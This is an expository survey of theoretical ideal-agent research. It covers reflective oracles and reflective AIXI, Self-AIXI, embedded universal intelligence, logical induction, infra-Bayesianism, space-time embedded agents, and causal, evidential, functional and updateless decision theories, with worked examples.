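Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, the best response is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best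 response may fall outside the class.

Adding the missing best response to the class doesn't solve the problem. The opponent now has one more strategy to consider, which can move its best response outside the class. Adding that response too can change the first player's best response again, and so on.

### How a reflective oracle avoids contradiction

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tried to predict the other by simulating them, each simulation would contain another, and neither player would ever finish.

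Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to stop this regress. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $T$ can flip coins and consult the same oracle. The answer must be yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

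Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the machine would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the machine would always output 1. The only consistent probability is 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time.

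A graph shows why a consistent answer always exists. The horizontal axis is the machine's assumed probability of outputting 1, and the vertical axis is the probability that results from the oracle's answers. The graph is at height 1 to the left of 1/2 and at height 0 to the right. At 1/2, the oracle may use any odds, so a vertical line joins the two levels. An assumption is consistent where the graph meets the diagonal, which happens on the vertical line at 1/2. Without randomization, the graph would have a gap there and never meet the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all machines at once.

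An agent can use the oracle to choose between heads and tails without simulating anyone. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\bigl(V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the expected value of each action. It then asks whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes. Suppose the second player shows heads 60 percent of the time and only the current round counts. Heads is worth 0.6 to the first player and tails 0.4, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and the first player always shows heads. The second player's best response is then to show tails every time, which contradicts the 60 percent. The contradiction disappears only when both players show heads half the time. Their options are then equally good, and the oracle provides the randomness.

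### Reflective AIXI

Leike and colleagues considered all environments that a machine can compute with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. Some of these machines may run forever without producing the next percept, and AIXI's universal mixture loses probability in such cases. The oracle assigns this missing probability to possible next symbols, so the probabilities always add up to 1. A program can narrow down each symbol's probability by asking the oracle about one threshold $p$ after another.

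Reflective AIXI maximizes expected reward under a universal mixture of these environments. Both the mixture and the agent are computable with the same oracle, so each agent's hypothesis class includes environments that contain other reflective AIXIs. This solves the grain of truth problem for a class that includes every computable policy.

Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm lists all questions. At stage $k$, it searches for answers to the first $k$ of them, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs the machines for $k$ steps to check for contradictions. If the current answers have no consistent extension to the next question, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the answers to any given question converge. The search is impractical because the first ten questions alone have about $10^{30}$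 possible sets of rounded answers.

Exact ties can keep an algorithm that approximates ordinary AIXI from ever settling on an action. The reflective version can randomize between tied actions, so its action probabilities are limit computable without any tolerance for error. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is better than any result shown for AIXI itself.

### What reflective agents learn to play

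A grain of truth lets an agent learn to predict what happens, but it doesn't make the agent explore. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two reflective agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. Each has a dogmatic prior, which makes it expect zero reward forever if it departs from a particular strategy. The first agent's strategy is to repeat heads, heads, tails, and the second's is to always show heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but its prior keeps it from trying.

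Thompson sampling avoids this outcome. If every agent samples environments from the reflective class and acts on them, the probability that a given agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to 1. This holds in every computable game, even if the agents initially don't know that other players exist.

Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor extended this work in 2025. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* reworks the proof for unknown games and allows players to have different sets of actions. It also fills a gap in the 2016 paper, which claimed Kalai and Lehrer's result for known repeated games without constructing the class of strategies that the proof needs. Bayesian players with a common reflective oracle approach a Nash equilibrium in known repeated games without added exploration. Contrary to the 2016 paper,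 they don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

An older impossibility theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. They add a tiny random real number to each player's rewards. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomize. But in matching pennies, if neither player randomizes, one of them would always want to switch, so they can't predict each other and both respond rationally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it doesn't allow arbitrary real perturbations, and that the oracle can adjust beliefs until the values are exactly equal. The reply is correct, but it means the result relies heavily on exact ties.

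### More than one oracle, more than one equilibrium

The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine all its answers. For example, a machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do what the oracle predicts. The oracle can satisfy the definition by answering yes to this question always, never, or half the time.

Games have the same ambiguity. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. They are in equilibrium if both keep left, if both keep right, or if both choose a side with equal probability. The first two equilibria are worth 1 to each driver and the third is worth 1/2. A reflective oracle selects one consistent set of beliefs for all the players, and another oracle may select a different one.

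An oracle has even more freedom in its answers about a machine that runs forever without output, because nothing the machine does can contradict them. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability distribution, we can choose these answers so that the resulting reflective oracle makes the distribution computable. They leave open how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

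The players must also share an oracle. Only countably many policies are computable with any one oracle, so an agent that uses another oracle may again fall outside the class. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify, though they speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Defining reflective AIXI therefore requires choosing an oracle as well as a reference machine, and agents with different oracles may lose the guarantee that they can learn to predict each other.

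### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has a universal mixture $\xi$ of environments, like AIXI, and a second mixture $\zeta$ of policies, which predicts its own future actions. After history $h$, it chooses

$$a\in\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore optimizes only its next action, while AIXI plans all its future actions.

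These one-step improvements can add up. As the agent observes itself choosing better actions, $\zeta$ learns to predict such choices, so the predicted future also improves. In a version that plans five steps ahead, the estimated value after those steps eventually reflects another five steps of planning, so the agent in effect plans ten steps ahead, and later more.

But Self-AIXI's wrong predictions about itself can also persist. In the button example used earlier for AIQI, going right gives a reward of 0.5, and going left and then pressing the button gives 1. If Self-AIXI knows this but its self-model assigns only a 20 percent chance to pressing the button, it values going left at 0.2 and goes right. If it had gone left, it would have compared pressing with not pressing and earned 1. Because it keeps going right, it never gets evidence that would correct its self-model, unless the self-model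 generalizes from choices elsewhere.

Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that the agent's policy belongs to the class of policies it is uncertain over, which is another grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues meet this condition with a reflective oracle. Another is that the agent behaves reasonably in situations its policy avoids. Wyeth and colleagues don't establish this, and they note that nobody has shown it to hold for any specific choice of classes.

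### Beliefs about universes

Self-AIXI has one mixture for its own policy and another for its environment, and it updates the first only on its actions and the second only on its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, replaces the two with a single mixture of universes. A universe is a rule that gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts, so each hypothesis describes the agent together with its world. Joint AIXI also predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, but it has no grain of truth about its own behavior.

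In this framework, an agent's own action can be evidence about other agents. Two systems may run copies of the same model, or may have arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues measure this by comparing the prior weight of a universe $\lambda$ with the weights of its policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ taken separately:

$$S(\lambda)=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)} .$$

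Suppose there are two equally likely policies, always cooperate and always defect. The agent thinks the other player is equally likely to be its copy or to have a policy independent of its own. The universe where both cooperate then has weight 3/8, while the separate weights multiply to 1/4, so $S=\log_2(3/2)\approx 0.58$ bits. A universe where only one of them cooperates has weight 1/8, so $S=-1$. The joint prior gives a tighter bound on prediction errors than separate beliefs do if the two players act alike, and a looser one if they don't. If $S$ is zero for every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

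### A prisoner's dilemma against a possible copy

Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A classical player treats the other player's choice as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $1+2p$, so defecting is always better by 1.

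Now suppose the agent gives probability $\beta$ to the other being an exact copy that will do whatever it does. If the other is unrelated, it cooperates with probability $q$. The expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2\beta+(1-\beta)\,2q, \qquad \text{defect: } \beta+(1-\beta)(1+2q).$$

Cooperating is worth $2\beta-1$ more than defecting, so the agent cooperates if it is more than 50 percent sure that it faces a copy, whatever $q$ is. With $\beta=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. This is evidential reasoning, because the agent treats its choice as evidence of what the other player does, not as a cause of it.

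In the repeated game, two copies can discover that they are alike. Suppose that each initially assigns probability $\beta = 0.30$ to facing a copy and cares only about the current round's payoff. Suppose also that an unrelated player would defect in the first round with probability 0.5 and in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.4. Both copies defect in the first round, which raises each agent's $\beta$ to 0.46. They defect again in the second, which raises $\beta$ to 0.52, and they cooperate from the third round on.

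With a different prior, the same algorithm defects forever. Suppose an unrelated player has a 10 percent chance of always defecting against a defector. Then however long both players defect, the hypothesis that the other player is unrelated keeps at least a tenth of its original weight. An agent that starts out 5 percent confident that it is playing a copy of itself never becomes more than about 34 percent confident. It would eventually cooperate only if its initial confidence were above about 9 percent.

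Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favors a high initial belief that the two agents are copies, because a universe with two copies takes roughly half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This holds for any particular pair, but there are many more pairs of different agents. If each policy takes 100 bits, a universe with two copies outweighs any given universe with two different agents by a factor of about $2^{100}$, but there may be nearly that many possible second agents. The total odds depend on how many bits it takes to encode "copy the first agent" instead of "read a second program". That number depends on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can determine whether two identical agents cooperate.

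### Equilibria between similar agents

Meulemans and colleagues define two new equilibrium concepts. In one, the subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including any beliefs about its similarity to other agents, and nothing that actually happens contradicts those beliefs. They prove that agents with a grain of truth approach such equilibria in repeated games if their models also give some probability to every action.

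This last condition keeps the agents from having to divide by zero when they consider an action they are sure not to take. The problem returns in the limit, when two agents cooperate with certainty. Suppose we assign a small probability $\epsilon$ to another outcome and let it shrink to zero. If that outcome is both agents defecting, the agent concludes that if it defects, the other does too, so defecting is worth 1 and it keeps cooperating. If the outcome is this agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 3, so it defects. Both models make the same prediction in the limit, but they recommend opposite actions. Two unrelated agents could also each believe that the other mirrors its choices and cooperate forever without testing the belief.

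The second concept, the embedded equilibrium, requires a shared probability distribution over the universes that the agents' relationship allows, which is used to judge what would happen if an agent deviated. For example, genetic kinship or a designer's decision to train a system against itself might make agents choose alike. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the distribution includes only universes where the agents' choices match, but not if their choices are independent under it. The theory does not specify this distribution, and two groups of ideal agents with different distributions can settle on different behavior in the same game.

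These results require a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues provide by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor. It is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that consult the predictor itself, so it can make consistent predictions about agents that rely on its predictions.

### How far this solves embeddedness

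Reflective agents avoid the failure described at the start of this section because their hypotheses include agents like themselves. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, mainly because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power.

That reservation covers much of the original problem. Unlike Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, reflective AIXI can consider every environment in its class, but only because its computation uses no resources. It would therefore gain nothing from a faster version of its own program, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. The theory also cannot represent Soares's robot, which loses money because its computations produce heat.

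Hypotheses about universes could help with the anvil problem, depending on how the agent plans. A universe can include a falling anvil that makes the agent's later actions useless. Meulemans and colleagues' fully optimal planner would ignore this, because it replaces its predicted actions with the policy it considers best. Their one-step planner uses the predicted actions to value the future, so it could expect less reward after the anvil falls and avoid it. This less powerful planner may therefore account for its own vulnerability better, although it still needs an uncomputable mixture to do so. Logical induction starts instead from a reasoner that hasn't had time to work out all the consequences of what it knows.

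## Logical inductors, infra-Bayesian agents and agents run by their environment

A reasoner can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. The reasoner has all the observations it needs but hasn't done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is even, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a consequence can't be less probable than the statements it follows from. A perfect Bayesian is therefore as sure of the digit as of the axioms.

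AIXI doesn't have this problem because its definition assumes the output of every program is given, but Emmy, the embedded agent in *Embedded Agency*, constantly faces it because her world is too large for her to model completely. Logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and space-time embedded intelligence each define an ideal for reasoners in a position like hers.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

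Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. The reasoner publishes new prices every day while a slow deductive process reveals theorems. For example, the process might reveal every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters by day $n$.

A trader is a program that places orders each day. Its running time must be polynomial in the day number, and the amounts it buys and sells must vary continuously with the prices. We value its holdings in every world that the theorems proved so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values are bounded below but not above, so that it can gain without limit while risking only a finite amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no trader exploits.

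Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. Without knowing what φ and ψ are about, a trader can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this forever, so a logical inductor has to correct them.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Its prices converge, and if the axioms are consistent, the limits form a consistent probability distribution that gives theorems a probability of 1. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches 1, however long its proof is and even if no proof has been found yet. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that a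 trader could profit from such a pattern if the market missed it.

The construction has three parts.

1. The Budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than $b$ dollars.
2. The TradingFirm goes through a list of all efficient traders. It admits the $k$th trader on day $k$ and gives the version with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The whole firm can then lose at most $2.
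3. The MarketMaker examines how the firm's orders would depend on the day's prices. It searches for prices at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world, which keeps the firm's total gain below $1.

If some trader could exploit these prices, the firm's gains would have no upper limit either, because the firm includes a budgeted version of that trader.

The MarketMaker can always find suitable prices because traders' orders vary continuously with price. For example, if a trader in the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. If the orders instead shrink to nothing as the price nears 50 cents, the market can settle there. Reflective oracles avoid similar contradictions by randomizing.

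### Different lists of traders

The proof works for any computable list that includes every efficient trader at least once. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the algorithm's running time depends heavily on the list. They don't discuss whether the list also affects the final prices, but their construction implies that it can for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

Suppose φ is such a sentence, and the first ten entries on the list are copies of a trader who buys φ whenever it costs less than 65 cents. These copies control all but 0.2 cents of the firm's $2 stake. If the price settled below 65 cents, they would eventually spend their whole stake and own at least 3.07 shares, for a profit of more than $1.07 in the worlds where φ is true. No theorem ever rules out those worlds, and the rest of the firm can lose at most 0.2 cents, so the firm would gain more than the $1 that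 the MarketMaker allows. The price must therefore settle at 65 cents or higher. If the list instead begins with ten copies of a trader who sells φ whenever it costs more than 35 cents, the price settles at 35 cents or lower. Both markets are logical inductors over the same theorems, but their prices for φ settle at least 30 cents apart.

The list of traders thus acts much like the reference machine in Solomonoff's theory. However, the final price of an undecidable sentence φ is always at least $C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$ away from both 0 and 1, where $\kappa(\varphi)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints φ and $C$ is some positive constant. An inductor therefore never becomes permanently certain of something it can't prove. Given extra symbols for the bits of an unknown sequence, its limiting probabilities also dominate Solomonoff's prior, meaning they are never smaller by more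 than a constant factor.

All logical inductors over the same theorems agree in the limit on what the axioms prove or refute, but they need not agree by any particular day. We can replace an inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary prices, and it will still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable function bounds how long an inductor takes to become confident of a given theorem.

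The resource limit applies only to the traders. The inductor needs far more time than they do, because it must simulate more and more of them and search for prices that satisfy them all. The inductor is computable, so Putnam's argument still yields a computable sequence that it fails to predict, but computing that sequence takes more time than any efficient trader has. A limit stricter than polynomial time gives what Garrabrant and colleagues call "dumber" inductors, which run faster. None of these inductors is an agent, because the theory doesn't specify which questions it should think about or how it should act on the answers.

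### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A logical inductor still gives each sentence a single probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, represents a belief as a set $\Psi$ of probability distributions. The set is closed and convex, which means that it includes its own limits and all averages of its members. The value of a payoff $f$ is its expected value under the least favorable member:

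$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] .$$

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains the motivation with two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the second holds an unknown mixture of two colors. By symmetry, a Bayesian gives red a probability of 50 percent in both urns, but people often treat the two urns differently. Suppose an agent believes only that the probability of red in the second urn is between 30 and 70 percent. It will pay up to $50 for a bet that wins $100 if a ball from the first urn is red, but at most $30 for the same bet on either color in the second urn.

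Sets also allow a hypothesis to be incomplete. The statement "the left lever pays at least 0.7 on average, whatever else happens" corresponds to the set of all environments in which it is true, including environments far too complex for the agent to describe. The agent can therefore use a correct statement about part of the world without having a correct model of all of it.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) turns this into a guarantee. Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst expected reward of action $a$ that the partial model $M$ allows. An agent's regret against $M$ over $T$ steps is the amount by which its expected total reward can fall short of $T\max_a f^M(a)$ in an environment that satisfies $M$. If this regret is at most $R(T)$ for every model in the agent's class, then in the true environment $\theta$

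$$\text{average reward}\;\ge\;\max_{M\,:\,\theta\text{ satisfies }M}\;\max_a f^M(a)\;-\;\frac{R(T)}{T} .$$

The last term goes to zero over time if regret grows more slowly than $T$. If it is also true that the right lever yields at least 0.4, the agent can still count on 0.7, because the guarantee comes from the true model with the highest minimum reward.

This standard is easier to meet than the usual ones. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), most theories of learning compare the agent with the best action for the true environment or the best fixed action in hindsight. This standard compares the agent with the worst case that a true hypothesis allows. If the right lever always pays 1 but no hypothesis in the class guarantees more than 0.4, an agent that pulls left forever still meets the standard. An incomplete hypothesis can still take a lot of computation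 to use, because the definition limits how much of the world the agent must describe but not how long it may compute.

### Keeping a plan after an observation

Choosing by the worst case can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a fair coin decides which color wins. After seeing the coin, the agent can either bet that a ball drawn from the urn will be the winning color, for a prize of 1, or take a sure 0.4. If it plans to bet whichever color the coin selects, it wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so the plan is worth 0.5. But once the coin has selected red, the worst case is an urn without red balls, where betting wins nothing, so the agent takes the 0.4.

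Infra-Bayesian beliefs prevent this by including an offset, which is what the plan would have earned in the cases that the observation ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which implements infra-Bayesian agents in a finite setting, describes each member of a belief as a probability measure together with an offset. If the proportion of red balls is $q$, then after the coin selects red the offset is $\tfrac12(1-q)$. Betting is worth $\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=0.5$ for every $q$. Taking the sure payment is worth $0.2+\tfrac12(1-q)$, which is only 0.2 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan. Updateless choice also aims to follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

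The theory doesn't specify the class of partial models, their prior weights, the reward or how wide the sets should be. An agent that narrows the range for the second urn to 45–55 percent will accept bets that the first agent refuses. A set with one member is an ordinary Bayesian belief, so infra-Bayesianism includes AIXI with any reference machine as a special case and enlarges the family of ideal agents.

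### Which computations the world runs

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel apply these beliefs to an agent that is part of its universe. Each hypothesis covers combinations of computation results and states of the physical world. Hypotheses may describe the physical world in different terms. An operation called the bridge transform roughly determines which computations the universe runs. If the agent's program is among them, the agent can locate itself in the universe without a special channel for actions and percepts.

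For example, a screen might display whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can consider both answers, and under its hypothesis, what the screen shows depends on the answer. This dependence makes it meaningful to say that the world runs the calculation. If the agent had a single probability distribution over results and physical states, the transform would imply that almost every program is always running. The theory therefore needs sets of distributions that express real ignorance about what programs output.

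Its goals are more restricted than AIXI's. Under the theory's monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations. It couldn't, for example, want to stop a simulation because the simulated people are suffering. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and says that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

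### A program that its world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the agent's separate computer altogether. They first let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory, while an unlimited outside machine still runs the code. They then let the environment do the running as well. What remains of the agent is a string of bits in the world, such as a pattern of cells or a stretch of tape in a Turing machine. If $\pi_t$ is that string at time $t$, the ideal agent is

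$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

- $\Pi^{l}$ is the set of initial programs of at most $l$ bits, the most that the programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the string may grow beyond $l$ bits.
- $\rho$ gives the probability of each next string. It covers the agent's own computation, outside interference and damage.
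- $u$ is the utility of the sequence of strings so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of time $t$.

Actions and percepts no longer appear. The only choice is the initial program, and the programmers make it.

In Orseau and Ring's example, the world is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a pattern inside it, called the "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square may need to detect and avoid them.

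The formula scores programs in the world that runs them, so it also covers Soares's overheating robot. A program that generates less heat can score higher than another with the same policy. Self-reference needs no special treatment, because we evaluate every program and take the best one, whether or not it reasons about itself.

The paper defines such agents but proves no theorem about how they behave. The best initial program exists because only finitely many programs have at most $l$ bits, though finding it may be impossible. Orseau and Ring observe that once the environment can read an agent's code, no agent can match every other agent in all environments, because for each agent some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

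Wyeth and Hutter object that the theory assumes too little. For example, we can make any program of at most $l$ bits ideal by choosing a utility function that equals 1 if the agent started as that program and 0 otherwise. Even with the heart as its goal, the agent may not need any intelligence. In a Game of Life with no gliders, a square of four live cells never changes, so an agent consisting of only that square can be optimal. We can learn something about intelligence from the formula only after we have specified the world and the goal, and Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$".

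A later theory adds some of the missing assumptions. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) assume a world that can simulate any algorithm and whose rules are local and the same everywhere. They also specify a goal, "interactivity", which rewards behavior that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent which stops learning is suboptimal. They use the environment itself as the reference machine, which gives a principled way to measure program length within one world, but a different world would supply a different machine.

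### Predicting a computation larger than the agent

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program takes far longer than the agent can wait. Half the outputs are 2, a quarter are 0 and a quarter are 1, and no efficient method could find a pattern in them.

A logical inductor learns to assign nearly 100 percent probability to the next output being 0, 1 or 2, long before anyone could finish the run. It also learns to assign about 50 percent to 2 and 25 percent each to 0 and 1. The deductive process must eventually reveal the earlier outputs, but it can fall further and further behind.

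An infra-Bayesian agent's answer depends on its partial models. If it knows only that the output is 0, 1 or 2, it values a $1 bet against a 3 at the full dollar and a $1 bet on a 2 at nothing. If its class also includes the true model that each output has at least a 45 percent chance of being a 2, it can learn from repeated bets to value the bet on a 2 at 45 cents. Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, it can also consider whether anything in the universe is running the program.

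If correct answers earn utility and $\rho$ already reflects the outputs, the best initial program for Orseau and Ring's agent may simply contain the answers instead of predicting them. Each answer takes about 1.5 bits on average, so a limit of 1,000 bits leaves room for at most about 670 typical answers, after which the agent could always guess 2. The agent is small, but its definition assumes that somebody with unlimited computing power has selected it.

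### No proof of equivalence

Nobody appears to have proved any two of these theories equivalent. They define different kinds of object. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices, an infra-Bayesian agent is a policy with a set of beliefs, and Orseau and Ring's agent is an initial program. To compare an inductor with the other two, we would first need a rule for acting on its prices. Wyeth and Hutter list space-time embedding and infra-Bayesian physicalism as separate departures from AIXI and don't derive either from the other. The best initial program in a given world might contain a logical inductor, an infra-Bayesian learner or neither.

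The author's review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes the theory as the best current guess about a conjectured "attractor submanifold", a region in the space of possible minds that all sufficiently advanced minds would approach. A submanifold can be a curve or a surface as well as a single point, so advanced minds could all reach this one and still end up at different points on it.

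## Rival decision theories for an ideal agent

Two agents with the same beliefs and goal can still choose different actions. For a dualistic agent that maximizes expected reward, this happens only when actions tie, because each of its hypotheses takes an action as input and returns the probabilities of the next percept. An embedded agent must also consider facts that influence its action, such as a parasite that affects its brain. Its action is then evidence about those facts as well as a cause of what happens next. A decision theory specifies which of these connections the agent should count when it compares its options.

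### Four rules

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe such situations with a hidden state $s$ that influences both the agent's action $a$ and its percept $e$. If $u(e)$ is the utility of the percept, evidential decision theory gives an action the value

$$\sum_{s} P(s\mid a)\sum_{e} P(e\mid s,a)\,u(e) .$$

Evidential decision theory weights each state $s$ by $P(s\mid a)$, so it values an action $a$ by how good the news would be that the agent had taken it. Causal decision theory replaces $P(s\mid a)$ with $P(s)$, because acting now can't change a state that is already in place.

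Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. She is right 99 percent of the time, and the contents are fixed before the agent chooses. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so it takes one. A causal agent gives the opaque box some fixed probability $p$ of being full. Taking one box is then worth $p$ × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever $p$ is, so it takes both. The evidential agent would still take one box if the predictor were much less accurate, as long as her accuracy exceeded 50.05 percent.

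In a medical example that favors causal theory, half of all agents carry a parasite that costs them 10 units of utility and also makes them fond of cats. When handed a kitten, 80 percent of infected agents pet it, but only 20 percent of healthy ones do. Petting is worth 1 and has no effect on the infection. Everitt and colleagues calculate that evidential theory values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, so an evidential agent refrains because petting would be evidence of infection. Causal theory values them at −4 and −5, so a causal agent pets the kitten. Defenders of evidential theory reply that an agent who notices its fondness for the kitten already has this evidence, and petting adds nothing to it.

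Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, want an agent that takes one box and also pets the kitten. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one physical system may compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although no signal passes between them. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator. If $F(x)$ is the output of the agent's decision function after observation $x$, functional decision theory picks the action with the highest

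$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V \mid \mathrm{do}(F(x)=a)\bigr],$$

where "do" means setting the output to $a$ and changing only what depends on it. The prediction depends on it, so functional theory arrives at the same $990,000 and $11,000 as evidential theory. The parasite doesn't, so the agent pets the kitten. In Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis, evidential theory preserves too many correlations when it imagines an action, and causal theory preserves too few.

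Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging" illustrates this. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails and she asks for the $100. A causal or evidential agent that has updated on the toss sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Before the toss, the expected value of a policy of paying was ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays.

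| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Kitten | pet | don't pet | pet | pet |
| Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |

The updateless agent pets the kitten only if it regards the parasite as independent of its policy. It evaluates policies from its prior, before it observes anything, but it still needs a rule for which facts vary with the policy.

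A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls functional theory a generalization of Dai's theory, and the two agree on all four cases. Their recommendations can differ if functional theory chooses one action at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent see different symbols, A and B, and win only if they press different buttons. The best button for A then depends on which button the agent would press for B, and choosing an action for A alone doesn't determine that. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which removes the difference.

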